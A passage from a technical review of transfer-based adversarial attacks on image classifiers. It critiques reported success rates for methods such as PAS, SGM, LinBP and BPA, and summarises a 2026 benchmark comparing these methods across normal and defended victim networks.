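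Xu and colleagues copied the baselines' results because the attacks used different settings, but some of the figures don't match those in the original papers. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, their figures for MI and DI match Wu and colleagues' on Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. On Inception-ResNet-v2, their figures are lower than Wu and colleagues' by 10.7 points for MI, 8.4 for DI and 9.6 for SGM. Using the original SGM figure would cut PAS's lead on that victim model from 40.5 points to 31.0. The differences may come from another group's rerun of the baselines, but all of them favour PAS.

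By contrast, the DI row that mistakenly contains TI's figures for the defended victims makes PAS's lead over DI look smaller than it was. On ens3, for example, the row gives 42.76%, but DI's own rate was 34.84%.

The claimed improvement of at least 11.5 points seems to leave out Admix, which beats PAS on ens4. PAS's smallest lead over NAA, an attack on hidden features, is exactly 11.5 points. Its lead over Admix averages only 5.8 points across the six comparisons.

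A less visible problem affects the ablation, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Xu and colleagues report one average for normal victims, one for defended victims and one for all of them. With three defended victims, the complete search's overall figure of 83.94% requires eight normal victims:

(8 · 90.43 + 3 · 66.63)/11 = 83.94.

The overall figure for random paths, 29.43%, requires only seven:

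(7 · 33.34 + 3 · 20.30)/10 = 29.43.

The main table has seven normally trained networks, but the 57.36% success rate for searching only the residual modules is an average over eight. The eighth may have been ResNet-50 itself. If so, and if the attack always fooled it, the average over the other seven would be 51.3%. The random-path baseline apparently didn't get this boost.

These errors don't change PAS's first place among the structure-based attacks in these tables, because it leads most of those attacks by much more than the size of the errors. The size of its advantage is less certain, and a gap of a few points between a new attack and a copied baseline is weak evidence that the new attack is better.

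### A wider range of victims

Yu and colleagues argued that testing mainly on convolutional networks makes transfer look easier than it is. Their 18 victim models included transformers and two less common types, spiking networks and dynamic networks. The spiking networks, which pass discrete pulses between units over time, were converted from ordinary convolutional networks. The dynamic networks first classify a reduced image, then process parts of the full image if confidence in that result is low.

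The table averages the rates that they report with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, leaving out ResNet-50 itself. All figures are percentages.

| Victims | PGD | TI | MI | DI | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional | 34.0 | 28.8 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| 7 transformers | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.4 |
| 4 spiking | 45.4 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 82.9 |
| 3 dynamic | 8.4 | 26.0 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 |

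LinBP beats SGM on every convolutional victim but loses to it on every transformer. This supports the earlier suggestion that the choice of victims explains much of why SGM beat LinBP in TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li, Guo and colleagues, but not in Guo and colleagues' original tests.

The high rates on spiking networks may partly reflect mistakes these networks make even on clean images. Plain PGD examples made on ViT-B fooled a spiking ResNet-34 57.32% of the time but an ordinary ResNet-50 only 10.20%. The filter required only the surrogates to classify the clean images correctly, and converting a network to a spiking one can make it less accurate.

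Yu and colleagues also propose three stricter tests. One tests the attack against the prediction from all the victims' averaged logits, another counts how many victims each example fools, and the third counts an example as a success only if it fools every victim. They call transferability on these tests extremely low and report that no adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

Success rates on the third test are bound to be low, because they can't exceed an attack's rate against its hardest victim. SGM fooled ViT-L, the largest transformer in the test, with only 4.78% of images, and LinBP fooled it with 2.74%. An attack that fails this test can still do harm, since an attacker usually targets one system. But the results weaken claims that an attack is highly transferable when it has been tested on only a few convolutional networks.

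### Unequal knowledge and unequal computation

Two attacks can also differ in what they require of the attacker. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and classified them by whether the attacker can query the victim, what the victim returns, and the amount and quality of the attacker's data. They found that some papers give their own method more resources than the baselines. In one case, when they gave an older query-based attack access to surrogate models, the newer paper's claim to be better no longer held. PAS raises a similar issue because it uses a second network to score its paths.

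They also object to comparing transfer attacks after the same number of steps, because an attacker cares about success within the available time and some attacks take much longer per step. In their tests, some attacks ran for more steps and succeeded more often when all were given equal time.

Several of the methods here need very different amounts of computation for the same number of steps. Ten steps of LLTA need more than 750 backward passes, while ten steps of SGM need only ten. In the same time, SGM could average its gradient over about 75 randomly transformed copies of the image at each step, so a comparison at ten steps doesn't show which method would transfer better given equal time. Wang, Ge and colleagues ask authors to report computation because many recent attacks get their gains by averaging gradients over many copies.

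### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them on the same 1,000 images, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. They mostly used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but ran most of the transformer methods on a ViT. They tested the attacks on eight normally trained networks, half of them transformers, and on five defences: an adversarially trained network, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. Attacks that change the surrogate used MI as their base unless they had their own optimiser.

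The averages in the benchmark's tables include the surrogate. The next table gives separate rates for the seven other normal victims and the five defences, alongside the published average. All rates are percentages.

| Attack | Surrogate | Normal | Defended | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | ResNet-50 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| SGM | ResNet-50 | 47.2 | 34.9 | 46.5 |
| LinBP | ResNet-50 | 48.5 | 33.2 | 46.6 |
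| IAA | ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 36.2 | 48.1 |
| BPA | ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 51.9 | 66.5 |
| LLTA | ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| PNA with PatchOut | ViT | 58.8 | 37.9 | 53.6 |
| TGR | ViT | 68.8 | 44.3 | 61.7 |
| FPR | ViT | 69.3 | 44.5 | 62.1 |
| ATT | ViT | 72.2 | 45.0 | 63.9 |

SGM, LinBP and IAA score within two points of each other on normal victims. IAA did much better in the PAS paper's table for ResNet-152, where it led SGM by 18 points. IAA's settings come from a search on a particular surrogate, so the benchmark's settings may not have suited the method, or the earlier lead may have depended on the convolutional victims. On Inception-v3 alone, IAA still leads SGM by 9 points.

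BPA beats LinBP by 24 points on normal victims and 19 on defended ones. It ranks fifth among the benchmark's 27 model-related attacks, just behind LLTA. LLTA also transforms the image at random and uses many more gradients, so BPA's result is better evidence for changing the backward pass alone. The benchmark isn't fully independent evidence for BPA, because Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both the benchmark and the BPA paper (Wang, Tong and He). The benchmark doesn't include PAS, so it can't confirm PAS's lead over the other methods.

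FPR beat TGR by 7.4 points in its inventors' tests with ViT-B as the surrogate, but by only half a point on the benchmark's normal victims. ATT, which adjusts the gradients of individual tokens, beats both on the benchmark. These results weaken the earlier suggestion that changing the forward pass works better, though LL2S, the strongest attack from ViT with an average of 85.0% on the normal victims, also disturbs the network's attention. The benchmark has no result for plain MI from ViT, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improves on the exact gradient.

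Including the surrogate in the average can change which method ranks higher. The published averages, which include ResNet-50, are 48.1% for IAA and 47.0% for MTA. ResNet-50 is IAA's surrogate, but MTA trains its own, so the ordinary ResNet-50 is a victim for MTA. Without ResNet-50, MTA leads by 45.2% to 43.7%.

### Normal and defended victims

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that an attack's success on normal victims doesn't always predict its success on defended ones. The clearest example is TI, which averages 31.1% on the seven normal victims, less than MI, but 37.7% on the defended ones, more than SGM, LinBP or IAA. LinBP does better than SGM on normal victims but worse on defended ones. SIA transforms blocks of the image, while MFI mixes in fine detail from other images. SIA beats MFI by 81.0% to 71.3% on normal victims but loses by 51.7% to 57.5% on defended ones.

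The defended averages also contain many errors that the attacks probably didn't cause. Against the adversarially trained network, the lowest success rate of any untargeted attack in the benchmark is 38.4%, and most attacks score between 39% and 46%. The network presumably mislabels nearly that many clean images. If its clean error rate is 38.4%, SGM (41.3%) fooled the network on only about 5% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and BPA (43.9%) on about 9%.

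### Backward pass, image or surrogate

The benchmark also allows a rough comparison with other ways to improve transfer. The table shows each method's gain over MI in percentage points, again averaged without ResNet-50.

| Method | What it changes | Normal | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | Backward pass | +12.9 | +3.4 |
| LinBP | Backward pass | +14.2 | +1.7 |
| BPA | Backward pass | +38.3 | +20.4 |
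| TI | Blurs the image gradient | −3.2 | +6.2 |
| DI | Image | +16.6 | +6.5 |
| SIA | Image | +46.7 | +20.1 |
| OPS | Image and surrogate | +62.2 | +50.4 |
| AWT | Surrogate's weights, during the attack | +46.6 | +29.0 |
| DRA | Surrogate's weights, before the attack | +54.0 | +50.7 |

DI, a simple method from 2019, gains more than SGM or LinBP. BPA gains far more than all three, but the best methods that transform the image or retrain the surrogate still beat it. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, reaches 96.5% on normal victim models. For DRA, Zhu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate to make its gradient point towards less typical images.

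Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against ranking methods across categories, because an attacker can combine them. For example, in tests by SGM's inventors, adding SGM to SIA raised the success rate on Inception-v3 by 12 points. The methods also differ in the computation they need. Attacks that transform the image often need many gradients at each step, while DRA needs extra training once and can then use an ordinary attack.

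On the adversarially trained network, SGM, LinBP, IAA, BPA and LLTA all score between 41.3% and 47.7%, close to the network's probable clean error rate, while DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate's weights, reaches 70.8%. This suggests that a changed backward pass can't easily replace fine-tuning, which may bring the surrogate's gradient signs closer to a defended victim's than reweighting the gradients of an ordinary network can.
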